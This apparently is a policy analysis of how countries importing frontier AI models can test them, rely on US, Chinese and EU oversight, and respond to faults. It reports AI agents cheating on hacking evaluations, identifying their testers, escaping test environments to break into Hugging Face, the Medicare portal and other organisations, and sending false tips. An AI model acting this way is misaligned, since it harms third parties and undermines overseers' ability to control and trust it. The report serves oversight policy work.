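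Testers also have to read long records of a model's actions to tell whether it cheated. A model that cheats gets the flag by a route the designers didn't intend, so its score may overstate its skill. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Models may also be able to tell who is testing them. In another experiment, an agent that AISI had confined to a test environment worked out which organisation was running it and identified a member of staff.

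The most serious problem is that the tests can hurt people. During a routine hacking evaluation at AISI in 2026, AI agents took what the institute called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack in the incident. It has since tightened its security and says work remains. AISI has over 100 technical staff. A team of ten could also cause the kind of harm it was set up to prevent if it connected a powerful agent to a badly sealed network. A small country might do better to leave the most dangerous tests to a partner.

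### What other countries have done

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries besides Britain that have set up similar bodies, often with British help. The table gives examples of how testers in nine places got access to foreign models and what they did with it. Most of the non-British entries come from the joint exercises.

| Testers | Route to foreign models | Examples of work on them |
|---|---|---|
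| United Kingdom | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft; open weights | More than 30 frontier models, including Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 |
| European Union | Joint exercises; the AI Act also puts duties on developers | Hacking tests of two models, with Britain and Australia |
| Japan | Open weights | Grading of answers in Japanese |
| Singapore | Open weights and ordinary programming interfaces | Two models in ten languages; three office agents; regional tests for bias |
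| South Korea | Ordinary programming interfaces | The same three office agents, with separately built software |
| Canada | Open weights | Grading in the joint language test |
| Australia | Joint exercises; its cyber agency has the most advanced models by connection to the United States | Hacking tests of two models, with Britain and the EU |
| India | Singapore's regional challenge | Tests of four models for bias, including bias about caste |
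| Kenya | Joint exercises | Ten fraud tasks for the joint test of agents |

Of these examples, only Britain's include regular tests of closed models before release. Australia's cyber agency can use the most advanced models, but using a model to defend networks is different from examining it for faults. Abigail Bradshaw, the agency's head, said this access was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". The entries for Kenya and India are modest, but they cover local kinds of fraud and prejudice that British testers would probably not think of.

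### With a tenth of the staff

An institute with ten technical staff could probably repeat most of the British testing of open-weight models, because the weights are free, the computing is affordable, and much of the software already exists. Several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free program for running evaluations. Even CAISI saved work by rebuilding the browser-attack test in Inspect and using a ready-made Inspect version of a science test for its GLM-5.2 report. AISI has since released a guide to its engineering methods, a tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough, and another that helps staff follow what an agent did.

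A made-up example shows why this matters more to a small institute than to a large one. Suppose a good set of tests takes 15 person-years to build, and testing one model then takes three person-months. A team of ten would spend a year and a half building the tests before using them. If shared tools and tasks cut that work to 3 person-years, the team could start testing in under four months. It could then in principle test 40 models a year, more than it would be asked to test.

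AISI's hacking tasks were difficult in 2025 but nearly useless for testing the best models by May 2026, so an institute has to keep writing harder tasks and keep some of them private. Institutes that borrow the same tasks are also likely to miss the same problems. A team of ten should therefore borrow the tools and spend its own effort on tests nobody else will write, starting with tests for its own country's languages and public services.

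Other countries would struggle to repeat the most useful part of the record, which is finding faults that companies then fixed before release. That work requires experts in biology and hacking and, above all, the companies' permission to test unreleased models. AISI started early, hired people the companies already knew, and benefited from Britain's intelligence ties with Washington. Free software provides none of this. OpenAI might give two or three governments early access to a model, but a fourteenth institute with ten staff would have little to offer in return unless it could test something the others couldn't.

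This judgement rests on one well-documented institute, so it could easily be too pessimistic or too optimistic about small ones. A direct trial would cost little. The next time a Chinese company releases a leading open model, AISI and a ten-person institute could each test it for the same three weeks without seeing the other's results. They would agree in advance what counts as success. For example, the small institute's estimate of the model's lag might have to be within two months of AISI's, and it might have to find at least half the ways round the model's safeguards that AISI finds. Both should record the hours they spend, and a second small team could do the same work without Inspect to show how much the shared tools help. Nobody would need the developer's permission. For closed models, one American company would have to let a small foreign institute test alongside AISI before a release,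 then publish how many of the faults it fixed were found only by the small institute.

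## Does the home government review, warn and share?

An importing country can rely on a foreign aircraft certificate because the country that oversees the aircraft's designer reviews the aircraft, warns other countries about faults that appear later, and shows their regulators the evidence behind its approval. Annex 8 requires the review and the warnings, and agreements between regulators usually cover sharing the evidence. If the United States and China did the same for AI models, a country with few testers could reasonably leave most of the assessment to them. The events of 2026 give a fairly good idea of how far they do.

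### What American law requires before a release

No federal law makes a developer submit a frontier model for testing, or get anyone's permission, before releasing it. The nearest thing is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

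This is much narrower than a safety review. A model that was poor at hacking but good at explaining how to grow a dangerous virus would not be covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, and that nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't take developers' money, assess models independently. That would probably improve the reviews, but the centres would report to American agencies, so a foreign government would still see nothing.

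Developers can also submit models to CAISI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed testing agreements, and that CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements allow tests before and after release, but they are also voluntary. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), told American lawmakers that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company. It also said the June order could leave gaps if large developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

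California and New York have gone further on disclosure. Both have passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. By the time a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must tell a state emergency office about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But California doesn't test the model or approve its release.

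An official in Nairobi can read these published reports as easily as one in Sacramento. The reports may therefore be the most dependable thing the American system offers foreigners, although they mostly contain what developers say about themselves.

### How voluntary is the federal review?

The US government seems to have more control in practice than it does formally. CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported in July that the government was deciding who got early access to the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had previously chosen their own partners, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The White House said participation was voluntary.

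On 4 August officials met the leading developers to go over the new framework for vetting models. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and that only selected companies would know the details. Even some American developers were not told, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller labs were unhappy. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, calls the arrangement "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" and says Congress never authorised it.

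For an importing state, the secrecy matters more than whether the system is really voluntary. An aircraft's type certificate is useful abroad partly because a foreign regulator can read the standards the aircraft had to meet. If the US government raised no objection to a model after 30 days, a Kenyan official would not know which tests the model had undergone, what result would have been unacceptable, or whether anyone had looked at anything besides hacking.

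The companies have made some public promises since then. On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that developers should have under the accord, which are internal controls on their models, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

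The administration has begun to press the companies to keep at least one of these promises. By early December the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump set up to deal with AI, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This could help importing states a great deal if the auditors publish what they find, but the accord only has them report to the developer's board.

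### When the developer's own report is wrong

Because the government publishes so little, other countries depend heavily on what developers write about themselves, and they can't easily tell when a developer is wrong. Anthropic had not known about the weaknesses METR found while working inside the company in March 2026, so it could not have warned foreign readers about them in its earlier reports.

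A report can also mislead other countries about how long an assessment will stay useful. Suppose a developer writes that its models are improving at last year's pace, when they are improving twice as fast. A country that planned to retest them every six months would have to retest every three months to see the same amount of change between tests. It could not spot the mistake from abroad, because the evidence would be inside the company.

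### What China requires

China's law requires more before a release, but mostly on other subjects. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, which includes most chatbots. The assessment mainly covers the model's output, including political content that the government forbids, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The rules don't cover models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China.

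An importing state therefore learns little from a Chinese approval about whether a downloaded model would help someone break into a bank. It also needs that approval less, because most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight and it can test them itself, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. It can't do this with closed American models, so it depends much more on how the American government behaves.

### The Medicare breach

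Before dawn on Friday 19 June 2026, Canberra time, an agent inside OpenAI was working on a request to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

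Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later during a routine sweep of the inbox and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

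The prime minister's office learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach, then knew about it for at least 29 days before telling Australia. The Australian government took another 9 days to tell the prime minister's office.

Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the breach public in late September. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported him as saying that nobody was believed to have accessed personal information at that stage. OpenAI had also said in its email that it had no evidence that the model saw patients' records. But Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that the incident might have compromised three other government systems, and that Albanese had complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. Kobie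 (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, quotes Albanese as saying that the disclosure took "way too long".

A duty to report could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the breach and its email, though it would not have helped the company notice the breach sooner. Australia alone could have saved most of the last nine days by giving each large developer a contact who answers at night and can reach the cyber security coordinator. Any importing state could set this up cheaply, whatever the US government decides.

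OpenAI gave the warning, and the published account of the incident's first days describes no role for American officials. They may not have known about the break-in either. No federal rule required OpenAI to tell the US government that its agent had broken into a computer abroad. California's definition of a critical safety incident depends mainly on death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a break-in at a statistics portal probably fell outside it.

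### The reporting demand of 9 October

The US government acted a few weeks later, after a developer's model had misused American systems. Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, 19 of them in August. Police in Philadelphia also said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder. On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force said that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, and that the process was "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

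This was the task force's first action, and Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls it a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the developers. The demand covers more than California's law, which is limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. But the statement set no deadline beyond "immediately" and, as Curi and colleagues point out, did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be for not complying. It referred to a memorandum that the companies had signed with the White House but cited no statute.

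The demand might have helped Australia a little if it had applied in June. The task force told Anthropic to be fully open with "the entities involved and the public", and an Australian agency could count as an entity involved. In the rest of the statement, the task force asked for help for "any harmed Americans" and cooperation with federal and state police, but never mentioned foreign governments. A company that told only the US government about a break-in overseas could argue that it had complied, and the statement doesn't commit the US government to pass the news on.

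### Who could test American models in 2026

The American government also influences whether other countries can examine a model for themselves. Its decisions on this changed several times in four months.

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, placing export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable was on general release and has safeguards that restrict its hacking abilities. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reported that Anthropic would need a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it, with financial and civil penalties for breaches. Anthropic's own foreign employees also lost access. The company said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, including Americans.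 The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic announced the order and an American official confirmed it, but the reason for it is less certain. An unnamed official told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic believed the method worked in only one narrow case and would draw out similar abilities from other public models, including GPT-5.5, on which the government had placed no such controls.

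If Anthropic was right, the order is weak evidence that its models were more dangerous than others. Kahn reports that some observers saw the order as another punishment for the company, which was already fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release widely. A foreign government could not tell which explanation was right. An aviation regulator's airworthiness directive describes the defect and what to do about it. In June 2026 the home government decided that a fault was serious enough to withdraw a model with, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of users, but it gave those users' own governments no public explanation of the fault.

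The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, according to Winter-Levy, and afterwards Mythos 5 remained available only to approved partners. The EU negotiated for access during part of the summer, and on 10 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier announced that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. Regnier said the agency had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Getting access to Mythos 5 had taken three months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The EU is one of the world's largest markets, and its AI Office has the legal power to demand information from developers. A country with neither advantage would probably have waited longer.

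By 25 September, about two weeks after Regnier's announcement, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it described as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". It had not given Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AISI, which had tested Mythos Preview in April. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises that report and what followed. Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

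The request came after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all on 22 September. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that these were among the models the White House wanted to review first. Anthropic and OpenAI did not comment, so it is unclear which of the three AISI missed. If it missed all three, the public had access to the models before Britain's testers could report on them.

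On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the news entirely to the Telegraph and says neither company nor Trump's representatives responded immediately.

The evidence for these events varies, so the table shows who stands behind each one.

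| Date in 2026 | Event | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The US bars foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic; an American official |
| About the start of July | The suspension ends | Winter-Levy's account |
| 17 July | CNBC reports that the government now approves early-access partners | Two unnamed people; the White House says participation is voluntary |
| 10 September | ENISA has Mythos 5 and is testing it | A named EU spokesman |
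| By 25 September | Anthropic has not given AISI Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's announcement limits access to US organisations; AISI's director acknowledges the lack of access |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request about AISI | An unnamed senior US official; a British official the next day |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the US has dropped the request | The newspaper's report |

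Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI's access was in doubt for 17 days, which is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The restriction itself must have begun earlier, since the White House made its request before Politico heard of it. The Telegraph's report also does not show how quickly access resumed. A published AISI test of a new American model, conducted before the model's release, would be better evidence of a reversal than another statement from an official.

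### The American reason

A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted American systems to be secure before partners got a new model. The official who spoke to Axios in June similarly said the model should stay locked down until the government had hardened its security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This argument is serious because a model that finds weaknesses in software helps whoever gets it first, and the United States has a great many computers to repair. Every extra holder of the model also adds some risk of a leak. If Britain had a frontier developer under purely British control, its government might well want the same head start.

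Some of the benefit reaches other countries. The June executive order directs officials to set up a clearinghouse that finds software weaknesses and helps distribute the fixes. When the weakness is in an operating system used worldwide, a fix made for an American bank also protects a Portuguese one.

But the argument covers only part of what foreign testers do. Work on American networks would not have repaired the Australian Medicare portal, which only Australia could fix. AISI also checks whether safeguards hold and whether agents do things nobody asked for. Its findings have led developers to fix faults before release, so delaying that work makes American users less safe too. Giving a model to an allied government's testers is also a much smaller step than releasing it, especially when the two countries already exchange intelligence. The official's other reason, "because they're American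 companies", explains why Washington can insist on going first, but it doesn't explain how doing so makes anyone safer.

Whether the reviews overlap matters more than how long each one takes. Suppose the American review takes the full 30 days and the foreign institute then needs 20 working days, the period the EU code treats as enough for most evaluations. The two reviews would take about 58 days in total. A developer with competitors is unlikely to wait that long, so the foreign test would usually finish after the release. If the foreign institute started ten days after the Americans, both would finish within 38 days. American reviewers would still have the model to themselves for ten days, and the developer would wait only about a week longer than for the American review alone. Regulators already do this in aviation, where the FAA and EASA work on some designs at the same time.

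### What an importing state can rely on

An importing state can reasonably assume that American agencies closely examine the hacking capabilities of the leading American models, and that the US government will act if a model alarms it. The June order shows that the government can act within hours, even without an AI safety law. The importing state should not assume that US officials have checked the model for other dangers, or that it will hear about faults or be able to see the evidence. It also can't count on keeping access to the model while it looks for faults itself.

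What this means for a country depends on its size. Rearranging the earlier formula shows how likely the home regulator must be to have missed a serious fault before a second review is worth its cost. That chance has to be above

p = c / (q × L)

With the earlier figures, a review costs $3 million and has a 20 percent chance of catching a missed fault in time. So p must exceed 3 / (0.2 × 1,000), or 1.5 percent, for the country with $1 billion at stake, and 15 percent for the country with $100 million at stake.

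The smaller country can therefore rely on the US government for the general review, even if it thinks that review is poor, because repeating it would cost more than it gained. The larger country can do the same only if it has good reason to believe that American reviewers miss a serious fault in fewer than about one model in 67. No outsider can give it such a reason, because the tests are secret and may cover only hacking. Ten small countries that shared a review would be in the same position as the larger one.

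Warnings would be the easiest thing to improve, and they would help the small countries most. The United States could require a developer to tell a foreign government within, say, 72 hours of finding that its model had broken into that government's systems. The warning would reveal no secrets about how the model works, and it would go to a government that is already the victim. In the Medicare case, the rule would have cut the delay from at least 29 days to 3. American agencies would also need to pass on serious faults they found themselves, as the FAA does with aircraft.

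Sharing evidence is harder, because a full report on a model's hacking abilities could help an attacker. The US government could start by sending a short document to a list of trusted foreign regulators. It would include the exact version of the model, the dangers the reviewers tested for, the access they had, the faults they found, and whether the developer had fixed them. EASA gets a comparable package from the FAA before it decides what to examine. AISI and CAISI have already worked together on a Chinese model, Kimi K3, so they could produce such a document for American models without building a new relationship.

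Congress would have to act to establish the review itself. Hashim and colleagues describe three proposals pending in early December 2026. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The strictest, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a release. Such a law would give importing states a regulator with a defined job, which they lack now. But they would still get only a verdict unless Congress also required the regulator to publish its criteria and share its findings abroad.

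Importing states could judge any new arrangement by its results. For each incident that affected another country, they would record when the developer, the home government and the affected country each learned of it. They would also record how many of the home regulator's reviews they received before the model's release. If foreign governments usually heard about incidents within three days and usually got the review in time to ask questions, even a fairly large country could reasonably leave general testing to Washington and spend its money on testing for its own languages and public services. If the delays stayed close to those of 2026, it should keep paying for its own testers.

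## What can an importing country do with an unfavourable finding?

Paying for testers makes sense only if the country can act on what they find. It can try to persuade the developer to fix a fault, order a fix, keep the model off the market, or restrict how people in the country use it. The European Union has given itself broad legal powers over foreign developers and began using them in the second half of 2026.

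### The EU's powers on paper

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a set of powers meant to escalate.

The European Commission would normally start by requesting documents under *Article 91*, which lets it demand those that developers must keep and anything else it needs to check whether they comply. Each request must state a deadline and the fines for incomplete or misleading answers.

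If the documents aren't enough, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the Office evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific advisers. The Commission can ask for access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The text doesn't mention a model's weights, so a developer might contest a request for them.

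The Commission can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can ask the developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate", but a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for these harsher measures. If the developer offers to reduce the risk voluntarily, the Commission can make the developer's commitments binding and close the case.

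The article calls these measures "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies if the developer withholds information or refuses testers access. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

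This could take a long time. Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's law on large online platforms, under which the Commission opened its first case within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office also has fewer people. In May Christoph described the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and the pool of outside experts qualified to test frontier models as even smaller. Pour Demain, a policy organisation, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

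### What Europe has asked so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI developers in the EU, found the office "very cooperative" before August. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies received requests. The questions covered security, independent testing and how developers monitor their models after release.

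By then the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on other organisations, Reuters reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their own evaluation. An Anthropic model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations.

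Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews made this public on 14 October in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson later said the questions covered how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

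These questions are too searching for a government to answer by testing the models from outside. But the answers still come from the companies, which have not always provided them on time, even when the law requires it. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, in which its models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service.

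On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after its powers began, the EU had obtained answers but had not announced a finding, a fine or an order to change a model. That is a normal pace for a regulator, but several new frontier models came out in the same period.

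### Does the law reach a model in testing?

The Commission may lose its first big case over whether the Act covers models that are still being tested. The Act's text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. The models that broke into other organisations were being tested. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to testing and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one in service.

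An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has European customers. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

The Commission could argue that the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but that exception fits an accident poorly. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI planned a trial on Hugging Face's servers.

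The Commission has a better argument for models that later reach the market. It told Soares that a developer's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On that view, a company that sells a model in Europe must also have managed the model's risks during testing. This fits the Act's purpose, since a developer can't assess a model's risks without looking at what it did in tests. The argument is weaker if the company never releases the model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market.

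Apollo Research has argued for another reading, under which the Act would also apply once a company starts using a system internally. The Act would then cover an agent that already writes code for its developer, even if customers could not buy it, but not an agent still being evaluated. European courts have not yet chosen between these readings. The choice matters greatly to an importing state because, if the exemption covers escapes, the EU's strongest powers begin only after some of the most serious incidents have happened.

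Even a win might change little about the model involved. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a developer can say it has shut down the offending model and is using a different one. Pandit would rather see regulators decide in advance what they can require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problems. That would deal with the cause and also protect countries that have no such law.

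### Persuasion without a law

AISI can do none of this, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only new legislation could change that. Yet AISI has prompted more fixes than the AI Office, including OpenAI's fixes to weaknesses in GPT-5 before its release. Developers have reasons to cooperate with AISI. Its testers are skilled, they find faults that companies would rather learn about before release, and they report the details privately.

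Persuasion works best when the developer already wants to fix the fault, and less well when a repair would delay a profitable release or make a model less useful. It is impossible to tell from AISI's public record how often developers rejected advice to make such repairs. Persuasion also gave AISI no remedy when the White House asked developers to hold back new models.

A legal power to demand access would have helped only partly, because the developer would have faced contradictory instructions from two governments, and American companies would probably have obeyed their own. The EU's experience with Mythos also suggests that such a power helps only partly. Before the AI Office had its powers, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic turned down a meeting with European legislators and the EU's cybersecurity agency, citing short notice (IAPP, the privacy professionals'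 association). The Commission promised that from August it would secure access to Mythos if necessary. The cybersecurity agency had Mythos 5 by 10 September, 39 days after the powers began. The law may have helped, but so may months of negotiation and the end of the American suspension.

### What smaller markets have tried

In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where the data were stored. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italian companies could still download and run DeepSeek's open-weight models.

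Italy's competition authority investigated whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. It closed the case after the company committed to better warnings.

South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of the DeepSeek app in February 2025. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website still worked. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed in late April. So a medium-sized market can make a foreign developer change something, even one that at first denies being subject to its law. But both countries were enforcing rules on personal data and consumer information, which are cheap for a developer to follow. Neither case shows that DeepSeek would have retrained a model.

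South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country, whom officials can question. The responsible ministry can investigate and order corrections. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For the company with a turnover of €30 billion, the EU's maximum would be tens of thousands of times higher. Because the Korean fine is too small to matter, a developer that obeys the law will do so to protect its reputation and its sales in the country.

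In February 2025 Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices, which needed no cooperation from the company. In September 2026 its cyberintelligence chief suggested a legal right to test new models early and propose improvements. This would give Australian testers firmer access than AISI has, but it would not let them require the improvements, and a developer could respond to such a law by releasing its models later in Australia.

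The Australian officials' other idea, attracting OpenAI and Anthropic to train models in the country, could make a law easier to enforce, because a company with a data centre in Australia would have property there that a court could reach. But it could also give the companies influence over the government, which might hesitate to fine an investor it had courted.

### What a refusal costs, and who pays

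A country that refuses a model loses whatever the model would have done better than the next best one. Suppose a refusal lasts t months, the model is worth b more per month than the alternative, and there is a chance h that the fault would cause a loss L in that time. Refusing is worthwhile when

h × L > b × t

The larger country in the earlier example has $1 billion at stake. If the chance of losing it is 5 percent, refusing the model until it is repaired avoids an expected loss of $50 million. If the model is worth an extra $10 million a month and the repair takes three months, refusing costs $30 million, so the country should refuse.

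For a country a tenth the size, both sides of the calculation shrink by about the same proportion, to $5 million and $3 million. A small country therefore has as much reason as a large one to refuse a dangerous model once somebody has found the fault. The cost of a review, however, is roughly the same for every country.

A small country acting alone has limited influence over the developer. If it brings the developer $20 million a year in profit, the developer will probably make a $1 million repair to keep that business, such as improving the safeguards in the national language, but it won't spend $50 million on retraining. Ten such countries acting together would put $200 million a year at risk, which would make even the retraining worth its cost. A small state should therefore make precise demands that are cheap to meet when it acts alone, and save expensive ones for when it acts with a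 group.

The same reasoning applies to the EU's fines. A foreign developer with few assets in Europe could leave if staying cost more than the European market was worth to it. No large developer would leave so big a market lightly, but it would have less to lose by leaving a small state that copied the 3 percent rule.

A country loses least by refusing a model when a good substitute exists. Chinese open models are some months behind the American frontier, so a ministry that rejects an American model can use one of them instead. But many models share the same faults. If every leading agent follows instructions hidden in documents, switching agents won't fix the problem, and the country would do better to require hospital staff to approve what agents send.

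Developers can also deprive a country of a model by releasing it there late or not at all. In 2024 Meta announced that it would not offer the EU a model that handles images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable European regulation. Companies have an interest in exaggerating how much regulation delays them, so regulators should ask which rule caused the delay and what complying would have cost.

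If a model's weights are open, banning it mainly affects people who obey the law. A ban protects hospital patients from bad medical answers but does almost nothing to stop a hacker who has a copy of the model, so the country still has to repair its own systems.

### Retaliation

The developer's government may punish a country that refuses a model. There is a precedent for such threats in aviation. In January 2026, Transport Canada had not approved four Gulfstream business jets that the FAA had already certified. On 29 January, President Trump said the United States would withdraw its certification of Bombardier's Global Express jets and every other aircraft made in Canada. He also threatened a 50 percent tariff on Canadian aircraft until Canada approved the Gulfstreams. A White House official soon said the threat to withdraw certification did not apply to aircraft already flying. American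 airlines operate hundreds of Canadian-built regional jets, so grounding them would have stranded American passengers.

Transport Canada was doing what validation allows. A threat like this does harm even if nobody carries it out. When Canada approves a Gulfstream jet after the threat, other countries can't easily tell whether Canada's engineers were satisfied or its ministers gave way. Canadian approval then becomes weaker evidence that an aircraft is safe.

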